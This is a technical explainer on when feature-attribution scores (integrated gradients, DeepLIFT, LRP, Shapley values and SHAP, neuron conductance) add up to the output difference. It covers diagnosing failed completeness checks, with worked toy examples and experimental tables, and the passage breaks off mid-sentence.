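Running the whole calculation in 32-bit arithmetic, including the two outputs, tests for a precision problem. If the residual drops sharply at the same step count, low precision was the cause. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic has a limited effect in Captum, because Captum converts the step weights to 32-bit numbers. That rounding can change each term by up to about six parts in 100 million, far too little to matter for most explanations.

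### Jumps in the function

Integrated gradients (IG) can fail the completeness check even if the code is correct and the arithmetic is exact. Let F(x) = 1 if x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, with baseline 0 and input 1. The output rises by 1, but the slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so IG gives x an attribution of 0. The residual is 0 − 1 = −1 at every step count. Completeness requires F to be continuous because a jump adds to the output without adding to the integral. A kink, where F is continuous but its slope changes abruptly, only slows convergence.

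Jumps occur in models that compare a value with a threshold, round it or pick the largest of several options. Some large language models, for example, send each token to the subnetwork with the highest score, and the output can jump when the choice changes. A decision tree's output is constant within each region of the input space and changes only in jumps between regions, so IG gives every feature zero and the residual is always 100% of the output difference.

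A steep ramp that falls between the path points can look like a jump, because its residual can also stay at −1 over several doublings. Ordinary runs of the model can distinguish them:

1. Run the model at many points on the path, and find the interval where the output changes but the gradients contribute little.
2. Run the model at the midpoint of that interval, and see how the change divides between the two halves.
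3. Keep halving the part with the larger change.

A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0.503 and x = 0.513 has an output of 0.7 at x = 0.51. Halving the interval from 0.50 to 0.52 therefore puts 70% of the rise in the lower half and 30% in the upper half. With a jump from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, one half always contains the whole rise. If the starting interval is 0.48 to 0.52, it is only 0.00004 wide after ten halvings, and the output still changes by 1 across it. A continuous function that steep would need so many steps that it could be treated as a jump.

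Replacing the jump with a steep sigmoid such as σ(100(x − 0.5)) restores completeness, given enough steps. But the attributions then apply to the smoothed function, which differs from the original near the threshold. If the threshold matters to the user, a method that doesn't rely on gradients is a better choice.

### Methods that don't promise the exact sum

A large residual isn't evidence of an error if the method isn't designed to make its scores sum to the output difference. Taimeskhanov and Garreau, for example, give up completeness because they consider it too restrictive when combined with other requirements. They first define attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then build other models from these functions. Their framework also covers decision trees, where IG returns only zeros. In one version, a feature's score is the model's average output when that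 feature keeps its actual value and the others vary evenly over their range. For a model with two features that always returns 5, both scores are 5, so they sum to 10, although the output difference is 0.

Other methods are designed to give scores that add up approximately to a different total. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAMPE, a method for image classifiers that doesn't use a chosen baseline. It starts from the image and changes it in small steps that raise the classifier's loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the original label falls. At each step, it makes several noisy copies of the current image, adding noise separately to coarse shapes and fine details, and averages their gradients. A pixel's attribution is the sum, over all steps, of the average gradient times the pixel's change.

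The attributions should add up approximately to the change in loss along this path, so it would be a mistake to compare them with the change in a class score from a black baseline. The derivation by Yavari and colleagues assumes that the steps are small enough for the loss to be nearly linear within each one, and that the average gradient of the variants is close to the gradient at the current image.

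Smaller steps improve only the accuracy of the linear approximation. FAMPE can still take gradients at the wrong points, because it computes them on variants of the image in which coarse shapes are multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 and fine details by 1 minus that weight. With a weight of one half, the variants have on average half the strength of the image. In an invented case with a single pixel, the loss is x² and x rises from 0 to 1. The slope at x is 2x, but at the half-strength variant it is only x, so the attributions approach a total of 0.5 instead of 1 as the steps shrink. The error could be smaller or larger for real images, so an error that remains with smaller steps doesn't prove that a FAMPE implementation has a bug.

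### The numerical checks in XU-RS

Achara and colleagues' tests of XU-RS help in judging how much a failed check harms an explanation, because the tests measured both the residual and the stability of the ranking on the same examples.

XU-RS explains the uncertainty of classifiers that choose among four answers, A to D. These classifiers can assign probability to a group of answers without splitting it among them. Suppose a model assigns 0.1 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.8 to "B or C". The probability of C is then between 0.1 and 0.9. The width of this range, 0.8, is called the credal width and is the measure of uncertainty. XU-RS takes the difference between a question's credal width and the average for the baseline questions, and divides it among the question's tokens.

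For the numerical checks, the researchers wrote pairs of questions about fictional diseases, where only one question in each pair included a test result that settles the diagnosis. They trained a small output layer on top of SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, and explained the width for four questions that included the result. As baselines, they used questions from the training data, the paired question without the result (aligned token by token), and an all-zero embedding. They repeated the calculations with different numbers of samples and different seeds. The table gives the median over the four cases, with the limits they had set.

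| Baseline | Rank correlation between runs | Residual | Relative difference between attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 0.995 | 0.065 | 0.156 |
| Paired question | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| All-zero embedding | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.338 |
| Limit | at least 0.95 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.10 |

All three baselines pass the ranking test and fail the completeness check. With training questions as the baseline, the order of the tokens hardly changes, but the residual is more than six times the limit. The zero baseline has a much larger residual, 0.643, which is nearly two thirds of the largest possible output difference because a width is always between 0 and 1.

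The high rank correlations show that the rankings are stable but not that they are correct, because two runs with the same systematic error would also agree. Four cases is also a small sample, and Achara and colleagues designed some of the follow-up checks after seeing test results.

Next, they replaced random sampling with IG along the whole path in 32-bit arithmetic, using more points. All four cases then passed for the paired questions, with a largest residual of 0.000011. The earlier failures for this baseline therefore came from the numerical approximation, not from a lasting fault such as a jump or a detached branch. Because they made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed to the improvement.

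One of the four cases also had a refined calculation with 128 training questions as baselines. It used 512 points for 123 of the baselines and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradients. The mean residual per baseline fell to 0.004 (the limit was 0.01) and the largest to 0.025 (the limit was 0.05). Using 2,048 points for every baseline would have taken 262,144 gradients, more than three times as many. Because each baseline was checked separately, the extra computation could be limited to those with large residuals.

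The researchers didn't refine the zero-baseline calculation, so the cause of its residual is still unknown. Too few samples could plausibly explain it, because gradients in language models can be very large near an all-zero input. Doubling the number of points a few times in 32-bit arithmetic would test this. If the residual levelled off, the next step would be to compare the gradients with ordinary runs of the model.

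### Which uses survive a failed check

The cause of the failure matters more than its size. If the mistake is only in the check, such as using the output difference for the wrong class, the attributions may still be good. Once the user corrects the comparison, the failure no longer rules out any use of them.

Even when the integration is too coarse, the ranking of the most important features is often still about right. In Swain and Singhi's experiment, going from 32 to 128 evenly spaced steps cut the average residual of IG on InceptionV3 by about four fifths. On the same network, Singhi and Kumari measured insertion scores, which depend only on the order of the pixels. The score rose from 0.129 with 32 steps to 0.133 with 64 and 0.135 with 128, so the ranking improved very little, at least by this measure.

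Researchers can also test a ranking directly. In their main experiment, on medical exam questions, Achara and colleagues set the embedding of the highest-ranked token to zero and measured the change in the width. On average, this change was larger than the change for random tokens by 0.038 for SmolLM3-3B and 0.045 for Llama-2-7B, with 100 questions for each model. These attributions came from random sampling without the 32-bit refinement. The result supports using the attributions to find tokens that affect the width, but it doesn't show that the exact scores are correct.

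Rankings are also unreliable if the gradients miss part of the function. In the jump example, the only feature that matters gets a score of 0. A detached branch can also put a decisive feature at the bottom of the ranking, and the faulty ranking can still be stable from run to run. So if the residual levels off, even the ranking can't be trusted until the user has found the cause.

The check must pass before the scores are used for anything that depends on their amounts, such as percentages of the total, comparisons of a feature's score between two customers, or the signs of small scores. In the insurance example, reporting the 50 missing from the attributions as "other factors" is justified only if the user has traced it to a feature left out of the sum. If the 50 comes from coarse integration, the error could be in any of the scores, including the 120 for late payments.

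## Completeness in methods that do not integrate

When IG fails the check, the first remedy is more steps. DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Shapley methods are also designed so that their scores add up, but they have no step count to raise. The first two work backwards through the network with a separate rule for each operation, so the scores don't add up when a rule is wrong or missing. Shapley methods switch features on one at a time, which makes the sum exact even when the individual scores are poor.

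### DeepLIFT's multipliers

DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and records how much each unit changes between the two runs. For a unit t, this change is Δt. Shrikumar and colleagues define the multiplier from a unit x to a unit t as

m(x → t) = (contribution of x to Δt) / Δx

It resembles a slope, but it covers the whole change from baseline to input instead of a tiny step. Two rules set the multipliers between neighbouring units:

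- In a linear layer, y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the multiplier from xᵢ to y is the weight wᵢ.
- For an activation function with a single input, such as a ReLU, the multiplier is Δy / Δx.

With either rule, the contributions to a unit add up to its change. In a linear layer, Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ, because the bias b is the same in both runs and cancels. An activation function has only one input, so that input gets credit for the whole change.

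To connect distant units, DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each route through the network and adds up the routes, as the chain rule does with derivatives. With inputs xᵢ, hidden units yⱼ and output z,

m(xᵢ → z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → z)

The attribution of xᵢ is Δxᵢ × m(xᵢ → z). Adding these up and changing the order of summation gives

Σᵢ Δxᵢ m(xᵢ → z) = Σⱼ [Σᵢ Δxᵢ m(xᵢ → yⱼ)] m(yⱼ → z) = Σⱼ Δyⱼ m(yⱼ → z) = Δz

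The sum in square brackets is Δyⱼ because the contributions to each hidden unit add up to that unit's change, and the last step uses the same fact for the output. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of layers. Shrikumar and colleagues call completeness "summation-to-delta".

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from 0 to 2, the plain gradient gave x a score of 0, and IG with ten right-endpoint steps gave 0.8. DeepLIFT gives the exact score of 1 in one backward pass. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and its output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ReLU's multiplier is the ratio of these changes, 1/2. The two minus signs in the function each add a multiplier of −1, so the multiplier from x to the output is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives 1.

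*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that Δy / Δx is the average gradient of the activation function between the two runs. IG averages the gradient of the whole network, whereas DeepLIFT averages at each activation function separately and then multiplies the averages. The results generally differ because an average of products is not generally equal to the product of the averages. In the paper's experiments, DeepLIFT usually approximated IG well, especially for simple models.

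Both methods satisfy completeness, so it can't be used to decide which split is better. The same is true of two versions of DeepLIFT. For min(x₁, x₂), computed as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs going from (0, 0) to (3, 2), the rules above give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 2. Shrikumar and colleagues find this misleading, since both inputs matter to a minimum. Their alternative rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative parts of each unit's change separately and gives each input a score of 1.

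### Where the multipliers break down

If a unit's input hardly changes, Δy / Δx divides one tiny number by another, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient instead. The resulting error is small because the unit's contribution is small.

Completeness fails by more with multiplication, because both inputs of a product can change and neither of the two rules covers that case. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with the slope of each activation function replaced by Δy / Δx. This makes the method easy to program, but every other operation, including multiplication, keeps its ordinary gradient. When the inputs of x₁x₂ change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each feature therefore gets 1, as it did with the slopes at the input, and the scores total 2 although the output changes by 1.

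For a product uv whose factors change by Δu and Δv, the gradients at the input give a total of

vΔu + uΔv = Δ(uv) + ΔuΔv

so the residual is ΔuΔv, multiplied by whatever multiplier leads from the product to the output. It is zero if only one factor changes. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the function is ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). From (0, 0) to (3, 2), both factors rise from 0 to 2 and the output rises by 4. DeepLIFT with ordinary gradients for the product gives each feature 4, so the residual is 8 − 4 = 4, which is 2 × 2.

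Averaging each factor over the two runs fixes this. If u' and v' are the values at the baseline, the multiplier for u becomes (v + v')/2 and the multiplier for v becomes (u + u')/2. The contributions then add up to exactly Δ(uv), and in the first example x₁ and x₂ get 1/2 each, as they do with IG.

Products are common in modern networks. Attention layers in transformers multiply two computed quantities, and the gates in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT fails to produce meaningful results on recurrent networks with such gates.

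A DeepLIFT residual well above rounding error therefore usually means that some operation has no suitable rule. By the same derivation, the products of each unit's change and its multiplier should add up to Δz at any layer that all routes to the output pass through. A developer can find the faulty operation by checking this total layer by layer, starting at the output. The operation lies between the first layer where the total is wrong and the layer checked just before it.

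### Relevance, biases and stabilisers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but without a baseline. It treats the output F(x) as a quantity of relevance and passes it down from each layer to the one below. If the total relevance stays the same at every layer, a property called conservation, the input scores add up to F(x) rather than F(x) − F(x').

A common way to pass relevance down is the ε-rule. For a unit with z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, it gives input i the following share of the unit's relevance:

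wᵢxᵢ / (z + ε × sign(z))

The stabiliser ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. For y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 at (1, 1), the output is 3. With ε = 0, each input gets a third of the relevance, which is 1, so the inputs receive 2 of 3. The bias absorbs the remaining 1. A stabiliser takes a share too:

| ε | x₁ | x₂ | Absorbed by the bias | Absorbed by the stabiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
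| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The stabiliser absorbs some relevance at each layer, and the loss accumulates. If ε is a tenth of |z| at every unit of a network without biases, each layer passes on 10/11 of the relevance, so 39% is left after ten layers.

Some versions of the rule leave the bias out of the denominator, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. Each input then gets 1.5 and the total is 3. This conserves relevance, but it attributes to the inputs a constant that does not depend on their values.

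With the bias in the denominator, a shortfall in the inputs' total is not an error in itself. The full check for LRP is whether the shares of the inputs, biases and stabilisers together add up to F(x). In a ReLU network the biases' shares are easy to compute. Ancona and colleagues prove that the ε-rule is then equivalent to gradient times input (leaving aside the effect of the stabiliser), and the same product gives the share of each bias:

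F(x) = Σ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σ b × ∂F/∂b

The second sum runs over all the biases in the network. It is zero in the bias-free networks of Hesse and colleagues, which is why a single gradient was enough there.

The biases' shares can be much larger than the output. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit ReLU(x − 10). At x = 10.01 its output is 0.01, but gradient times input gives x a score of 10.01 and the bias a score of −10. At x = 9.99 the output and both scores are 0. The equation above holds at both points, although the score of x changes by about 10 and the output by only 0.01. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives x a score of 0.01 at the first point and 0 at the second.

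For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, LRP assigns the whole output of 1 to the outer bias and none to x. It therefore explains the rise in output from 0 to 1 no better than the plain gradient does.

Activation functions that are not zero at zero cause a different problem. Suppose z = 1.01 − 1.00 = 0.01, with one term from each input, and the output is the sigmoid of z, which is 0.5025. The ε-rule, with a negligible ε, multiplies this output by 1.01/0.01 for the first input and by −1.00/0.01 for the second, which gives scores of about 50.75 and −50.25. They add up to 0.50, so the rule conserves relevance, but the scores are useless. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule fails to produce meaningful attributions for sigmoid and softplus networks, and they suspect division by small values of z is the reason.

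### Conservation in transformers

Two components of transformers break conservation when relevance is computed as gradient times input. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) derives how much relevance is lost in each.

The first is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. It has a small constant ε of its own, added to the variance to prevent division by zero. Ali and colleagues prove that

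relevance below LayerNorm = ε / (variance + ε) × relevance above it

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about 1/100,000 of the relevance remains after passing back through LayerNorm. The fraction is below 1 whenever LayerNorm's inputs differ from one another, so gradient times input does not conserve relevance through LayerNorm unless the total relevance at its output is zero.

For example, LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), because the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. It also turns (6, 2) into (1, −1), so scaling the input up or down doesn't change the output. The sum of gradient times input is the rate at which the output changes as the whole input scales up. It must therefore be zero, apart from the small contribution of ε.

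Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the standard deviation as a constant. In the example, the first output becomes (x₁ − x₂)/2 divided by the constant 1. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1.

The second component is the attention head. For each position in a text, it computes a weighted average of the vectors that represent the tokens, using weights that it also computes from the tokens. Because the tokens affect the output through both the vectors and the weights, gradient times input can double-count, as it did for x₁x₂. Ali and colleagues show that, for suitably centred inputs, the excess relevance depends on the covariance between the token vectors and the scores that determine the weights. The excess can be positive or negative, so gradient times input can give some heads too much relevance and others too little.

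The fix is to treat the attention weights and each LayerNorm's standard deviation as constants. In PyTorch, this means calling `detach()` on them and then computing gradient times input as usual. Detaching them removes gradient terms that would keep the scores from adding up correctly, unlike in IG, where a detached branch was a bug because it removed part of the gradient that the sum needs.

The drawback is that relevance reaches tokens only through the vectors being averaged, so a token that matters only because it directs attention to other tokens gets no credit for doing so. The repair also does not address the biases in the linear layers, which can still absorb relevance.

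AttnLRP, a set of rules from 2024, passes relevance through the attention weights. As You and colleagues describe it, AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, the token vectors and the attention weights. The weights' half then passes back through the softmax that produced them to the queries and keys, the two sets of vectors that the head compares to compute the weights. Ali and colleagues' version, which You and colleagues call CP-LRP, gives all of the relevance to the token vectors.

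Splitting products in half conserves relevance but makes the scores depend on how the programmer wrote the formula. You and colleagues use x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splits, coded as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splits, coded as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| IG from (0, 0, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, setting a feature to 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

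One experiment tested whether the order of matrix multiplication affects attribution scores in a trained network. It compared two small image classifiers with attention but no softmax, which had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied the matrices in a different order. The correlation between AttnLRP's scores for the two was 0.79, whereas IG's scores were identical.

You and colleagues describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally, but the softmax formula in their paper does not do so in general. It gives logit i the relevance

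Zᵢ × (Rᵢ − Aᵢ × ΣR)

where Zᵢ is the logit, Aᵢ the attention weight, Rᵢ the relevance of that weight and ΣR the total over all the weights. If every logit is 0, every logit gets 0, no matter how much relevance arrives. So an AttnLRP total can fall short of the output even if the code is correct and the network has no biases.

### Does conservation bring accuracy?

Ali and colleagues report that their repaired rules outperform existing methods on most of their tasks, which include text, images and molecules. This is consistent with conservation improving explanations. But the repair also changes how the rules divide relevance among the tokens, so the improvement may not come from conserving the total.

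You et al. compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one feature is removed. They used BERT, a 12-layer language model, trained to classify short texts from the SST dataset and longer film reviews from IMDB. They hid each token in turn with the attention mask, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. In a second test, they removed tokens from the highest score down and from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the two curves (larger is better), much as Miglani et al. did with pixels.

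| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two are practically tied on IMDB. To find the source of the difference, You and colleagues switched off AttnLRP's propagation through the softmax in only some layers. Agreement improved most when they switched it off in the middle and later layers. So even among rules designed to conserve relevance, agreement with leave-one-out depends a good deal on where the rules send the relevance.

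IG has the strongest guarantee of completeness in the table and the worst results. This is fairly strong evidence that a correct total is not enough for accurate scores, though the set-up may explain part of the gap. Leave-one-out hides a token from the attention layers, whereas IG gradually changes the numbers that represent it. You et al. also divide each set of scores by its total before correlating. Dividing by a negative total flips the sign of every score, and possibly of the correlation.

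Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. Its scores for x₁x₂x₃ add up to three times the output. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), a version of the saturated network in Shrikumar and colleagues' paper, they add up to 0, although setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Both scores are 0 because setting only one input to 0 leaves the output at 1. A method that matches leave-one-out exactly on these functions therefore cannot satisfy completeness. In the removal test on IMDB, leave-one-out ranked the tokens worse than both versions of LRP, probably because it tests tokens only one at a time.

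The experiment doesn't include unrepaired gradient times input, so it can't show how much accuracy the repair adds. It also covers only one language model.

### Shapley values and the telescoping sum

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model, the features switch from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in some order. A feature's contribution is the change in the output when it switches, and its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

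Let F₀ be the output at the baseline and Fₖ the output after k features have switched. The contributions along one order add up to

(F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + … + (Fₙ − Fₙ₋₁) = Fₙ − F₀ = F(x) − F(x')

Each intermediate output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, as in any telescoping sum. This cancellation holds for every order, and therefore for any average over orders. The model doesn't need to be continuous, so the sum is exact for decision trees, where IG returned only zeros.

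For F = x₁x₂ − x₃, from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 3, 1), the output rises by 5:

| Order | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 6 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| Average over all six orders | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 |

Twenty features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so software often uses a random sample. After a single order, the scores of x₁ and x₂ in the example are both wrong by 3, but the residual is zero. With 100 random orders, the standard error of each of these scores is 3/√100 = 0.3, a tenth of the true value, and the residual is still zero. The errors always cancel because an order that gives x₂ too much gives x₁ too little by the same amount. Unlike the residual of IG, which changes with the number of steps, this residual doesn't show whether the sample is large enough, so the user has to compare runs with different seeds or calculate how much each feature's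 contribution varies between orders.

If the software draws separate orders for each feature, the telescoping breaks and the scores no longer add up exactly. The residual then reflects sampling noise, unless the software afterwards adjusts the scores to force the sum. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a weighted regression, constrains the scores to add up to the correct total, so its residual is also zero whatever the sampling error.

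Users of Shapley methods often call completeness local accuracy. SHAP, an open-source Python library for computing Shapley values, writes it as

expected value + sum of the scores = F(x)

The expected value is the model's average output over a background dataset, and it serves as the baseline output. A SHAP tutorial trains a small decision tree on the AND function, which returns 1 if two features are both 1 and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 0.25. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and each feature gets a score of 0.375, half the difference of 0.75.

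SHAP's explainer for tree models, TreeExplainer, also has a faster, approximate mode that considers only one order of the features. If the tree tests x₁ first, learning that x₁ = 1 raises the average output from 0.25 to 0.5, and then learning that x₂ = 1 raises it to 1. The scores are 0.25 and 0.5 instead of 0.375 each, but they still add up to 0.75. SHAP's documentation warns that this mode puts too much weight on the lower splits of a tree, which here means x₂.

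### SHAP's additivity check

A check is still useful despite the telescoping sum, because SHAP's main explainers for trees and neural networks don't switch features on one after another. TreeExplainer uses an algorithm that works through the branches of the trees. DeepExplainer, for neural networks, applies an enhanced version of DeepLIFT and averages over background examples. The scores add up correctly only if these calculations match the model. SHAP's additivity check tests this by comparing the expected value plus the scores with the model's output, and it raises an error if they differ by more than a tolerance.

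The check is on by default in both explainers. In TreeExplainer it runs only for a model's raw output, such as the log-odds of a classifier, so users who explain probabilities have to do the check themselves. As with IG, the scores and the output must be on the same scale, either log-odds or probabilities. They must also belong to the same rows in the same order. If the order differs, individual residuals can be large but average to zero over the whole batch, which reveals the mistake.

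SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record both real faults that affect the sum and false alarms from the check itself:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32.0 | November 2019 | New additivity check for TreeExplainer and DeepExplainer |
| 0.34.0 | December 2019 | Looser tolerance in TreeExplainer, after the first proved too tight |
| 0.43.0 | October 2023 | New check for PyTorch models in DeepExplainer |
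| 0.47.1 | March 2025 | Fixes for tight tolerances, an integer overflow in the check, and wrong scores for missing data |
| 0.52.0 | May 2026 | Fixes for missing values and multiclass XGBoost models in the GPU version of TreeExplainer |

When TreeExplainer's check fails, the error message begins with an instruction to make sure the data has the same shape as the training data. Columns in the wrong order are at least as dangerous, because the shape is still correct. If the explainer and the model both receive the same wrongly ordered table, the scores add up to the model's output and the check passes, even though the prediction is meaningless.

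Missing values can also cause a mismatch. A tree sends them down a default branch at each split. Before version 0.52.0, the GPU explainer could send a missing value down a different branch from the original XGBoost model and therefore explain a different prediction. A check detects this only if it compares the scores with the original model's output. If the prediction comes from the explainer's own copy of the trees, both sides of the comparison can contain the same mistake.

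Attribution scores can fail to add up because the software uses the wrong starting value. XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, adds the outputs of its trees to a starting score, which can differ between classes in a multiclass model. Its GPU explainer failed to preserve these separate scores, which caused "multiclass additivity offsets" according to the release notes. If the true starting scores for three classes are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 but the software uses 0.5 for all of them, the residuals are 0.3, 0 and −0.3 for every example. A residual that is the same for every example therefore suggests a wrong constant, and the attribution scores may still be correct.

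**Unsupported operations.** If DeepExplainer has no rule for a layer in a PyTorch model, it uses the ordinary gradient for that layer. Without a rule for ReLU, it would again give x a score of 0 instead of 1 in f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). In 2024, SHAP's *Issues* page listed one report of scores for a TensorFlow model that didn't sum to the output, and another of a PyTorch module that DeepExplainer didn't recognise. The release notes show that developers have added rules over time, including one for the SELU activation function in 2024. Unlike a wrong constant, a missing rule distorts the scores themselves, and more background data won't correct them.

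**Numerical faults.** Rounding can trigger the check even when the explanation is correct, as the repeated changes to the tolerance suggest. The overflow in version 0.47.1 involved unsigned 32-bit integers, which cannot be negative. In that format, 3 − 5 wraps around to 4,294,967,294, so an overflow of this kind can produce an enormous residual even when the scores are correct.

The additivity check doesn't test whether the background dataset is large enough. The scores from DeepExplainer add up to F(x) minus the average output over whichever background examples the user supplied, so the sum can be exact with only one. SHAP recommends 100 examples for a good estimate of the expected output and 1,000 for a very good one. (The documentation states that the variance of the estimate shrinks like 1/√N for N examples. It is the standard error that shrinks at this rate, so going from 100 to 1,000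 reduces the error by a factor of about 3.)

Users can turn the check off with `check_additivity=False`. In one GitHub issue, a developer of a package that uses SHAP did this for the package's tests on skorch, a library that makes PyTorch networks compatible with scikit-learn, while noting that the scores might then be inaccurate. Turning off the check removes the error message but leaves the scores unchanged. It makes sense to turn it off temporarily to get the scores and calculate each row's residual by hand. If the residuals are tiny compared with the scores, the tolerance was probably too strict. If they are large and vary from row to row, the scores are not safe to use until someone finds the operation or data that causes the residuals.

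## Completeness for units inside the network

Developers who debug a network often want to know which of its internal units produced an output: single neurons, image filters, or the attention heads of a language model. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend IG to such units. They define the conductance of a hidden unit as the part of IG's attribution that flows through it. As the features move from baseline to input, the value hⱼ of the hidden unit changes too, and its conductance is

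Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × dhⱼ/dα dα

The first factor is the slope of the output with respect to the unit, and the second is the rate at which the unit changes along the path. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that this form is equivalent to the original definition, which adds up the flows from the individual inputs. If the input affects the output only through one layer, then by the chain rule the products for that layer add up to the rate at which the output changes along the path. The conductances therefore add up to F(x) − F(x'), just as the input attributions do.

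Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) again, with x going from 0 to 2. The hidden unit ReLU(1 − x) falls from 1 to 0, and the output's slope with respect to it is −1 throughout. The unit's conductance is (−1) × (−1) = 1, which equals the rise in the output. Two simpler scores fail the completeness check. Gradient times activation gives 0 because the unit is 0 at x = 2. Internal influence gives −1, which has the wrong sign, because it averages the slope but leaves out the change in the unit.

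Conductance satisfies completeness, but gradient times activation better predicted the effect of removing a unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten filters with the highest conductance on each of 100 photographs, switched them off one at a time and recorded the drop in the logit. The drops had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.49 with internal influence and 0.92 with gradient times activation. They argue that the test favours gradient times activation because switching off one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. In a second test, they trained small classifiers on the filters each method ranked highest. With ten filters, accuracy was 82% for conductance and 76% for gradient times activation.

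### The residual at a hidden layer

At every point on the path, the products for a complete layer add up to s(α), the slope of the output along the path. If the software uses exact derivatives and the same points and weights everywhere, the residual at every layer therefore equals the residual at the input, apart from rounding. If the residual is 0.01 at the input and 0.40 at a hidden layer, more steps won't remove the difference, because either the code has a fault or the units at that layer don't carry the whole signal.

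Some implementations avoid the derivatives dhⱼ/dα, which take a lot of computation for a large layer. They record each unit's value at successive points and use the differences instead. The residual can then vary between layers. It is zero at the last hidden layer if the output is a logit, because the logit is a weighted sum of those units. The conductance of a unit in that layer is its weight times its change in value, so two runs of the model are enough to compute it.

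Lundstrom and colleagues use such differences to find the neurons responsible for one region of an image. They split each neuron's conductance into a part from the pixels inside the region and a part from the pixels outside it, and recommend using enough steps for the two parts to add up to the whole. For a photograph of two traffic lights, they switched off the 1% of neurons with the highest scores for the right-hand light. The attributions moved to the left-hand light, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996.

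### Routes that bypass the layer

Lundstrom and colleagues write the network as F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the layer's values and G computes the output from them. This assumes that G depends only on those values. A skip connection breaks the assumption because it carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the layer's output.

A toy model from *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* shows the effect. Its output is

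d = a + b − ab

The hidden unit c computes the product ab, while a and b also feed directly into the output. With a zero baseline and the input a = 1, b = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The hidden unit rises from 0 to 2 and enters the output with a minus sign, so its conductance is −2. Since c is the only hidden unit, the sum over the hidden layer is also −2, which leaves a residual of −3 at any step count. The missing 3 comes from the direct connections, 1 from a and 2 from b.

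The scores add up only if every route from input to output passes through exactly one of the counted units. For example, the attributions of a and b are 0 and 1, which already add up to the output difference of 1, so including c would incorrectly bring the total to −1.

Transformers have skip connections around every attention layer, so the heads of one layer never form a complete set. The paper measures how much of the output difference bypasses them in ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 12 heads per block. For photographs of pill bottles, nearly all of the difference travels along routes that bypass the heads of both block 1 and block 10, so the scores of those heads would add up to almost none of it.

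Scoring the skip connection as an extra unit alongside the heads restores completeness. So does scoring the network's values at every position in the text or image, after the skip connection has rejoined the main route.

### The contribution of a whole path

The same paper goes below single units and gives a score to each path through the network, meaning a chain of connected units from one input to the output. With two hidden layers, the contribution of the path from input i through units j and k is

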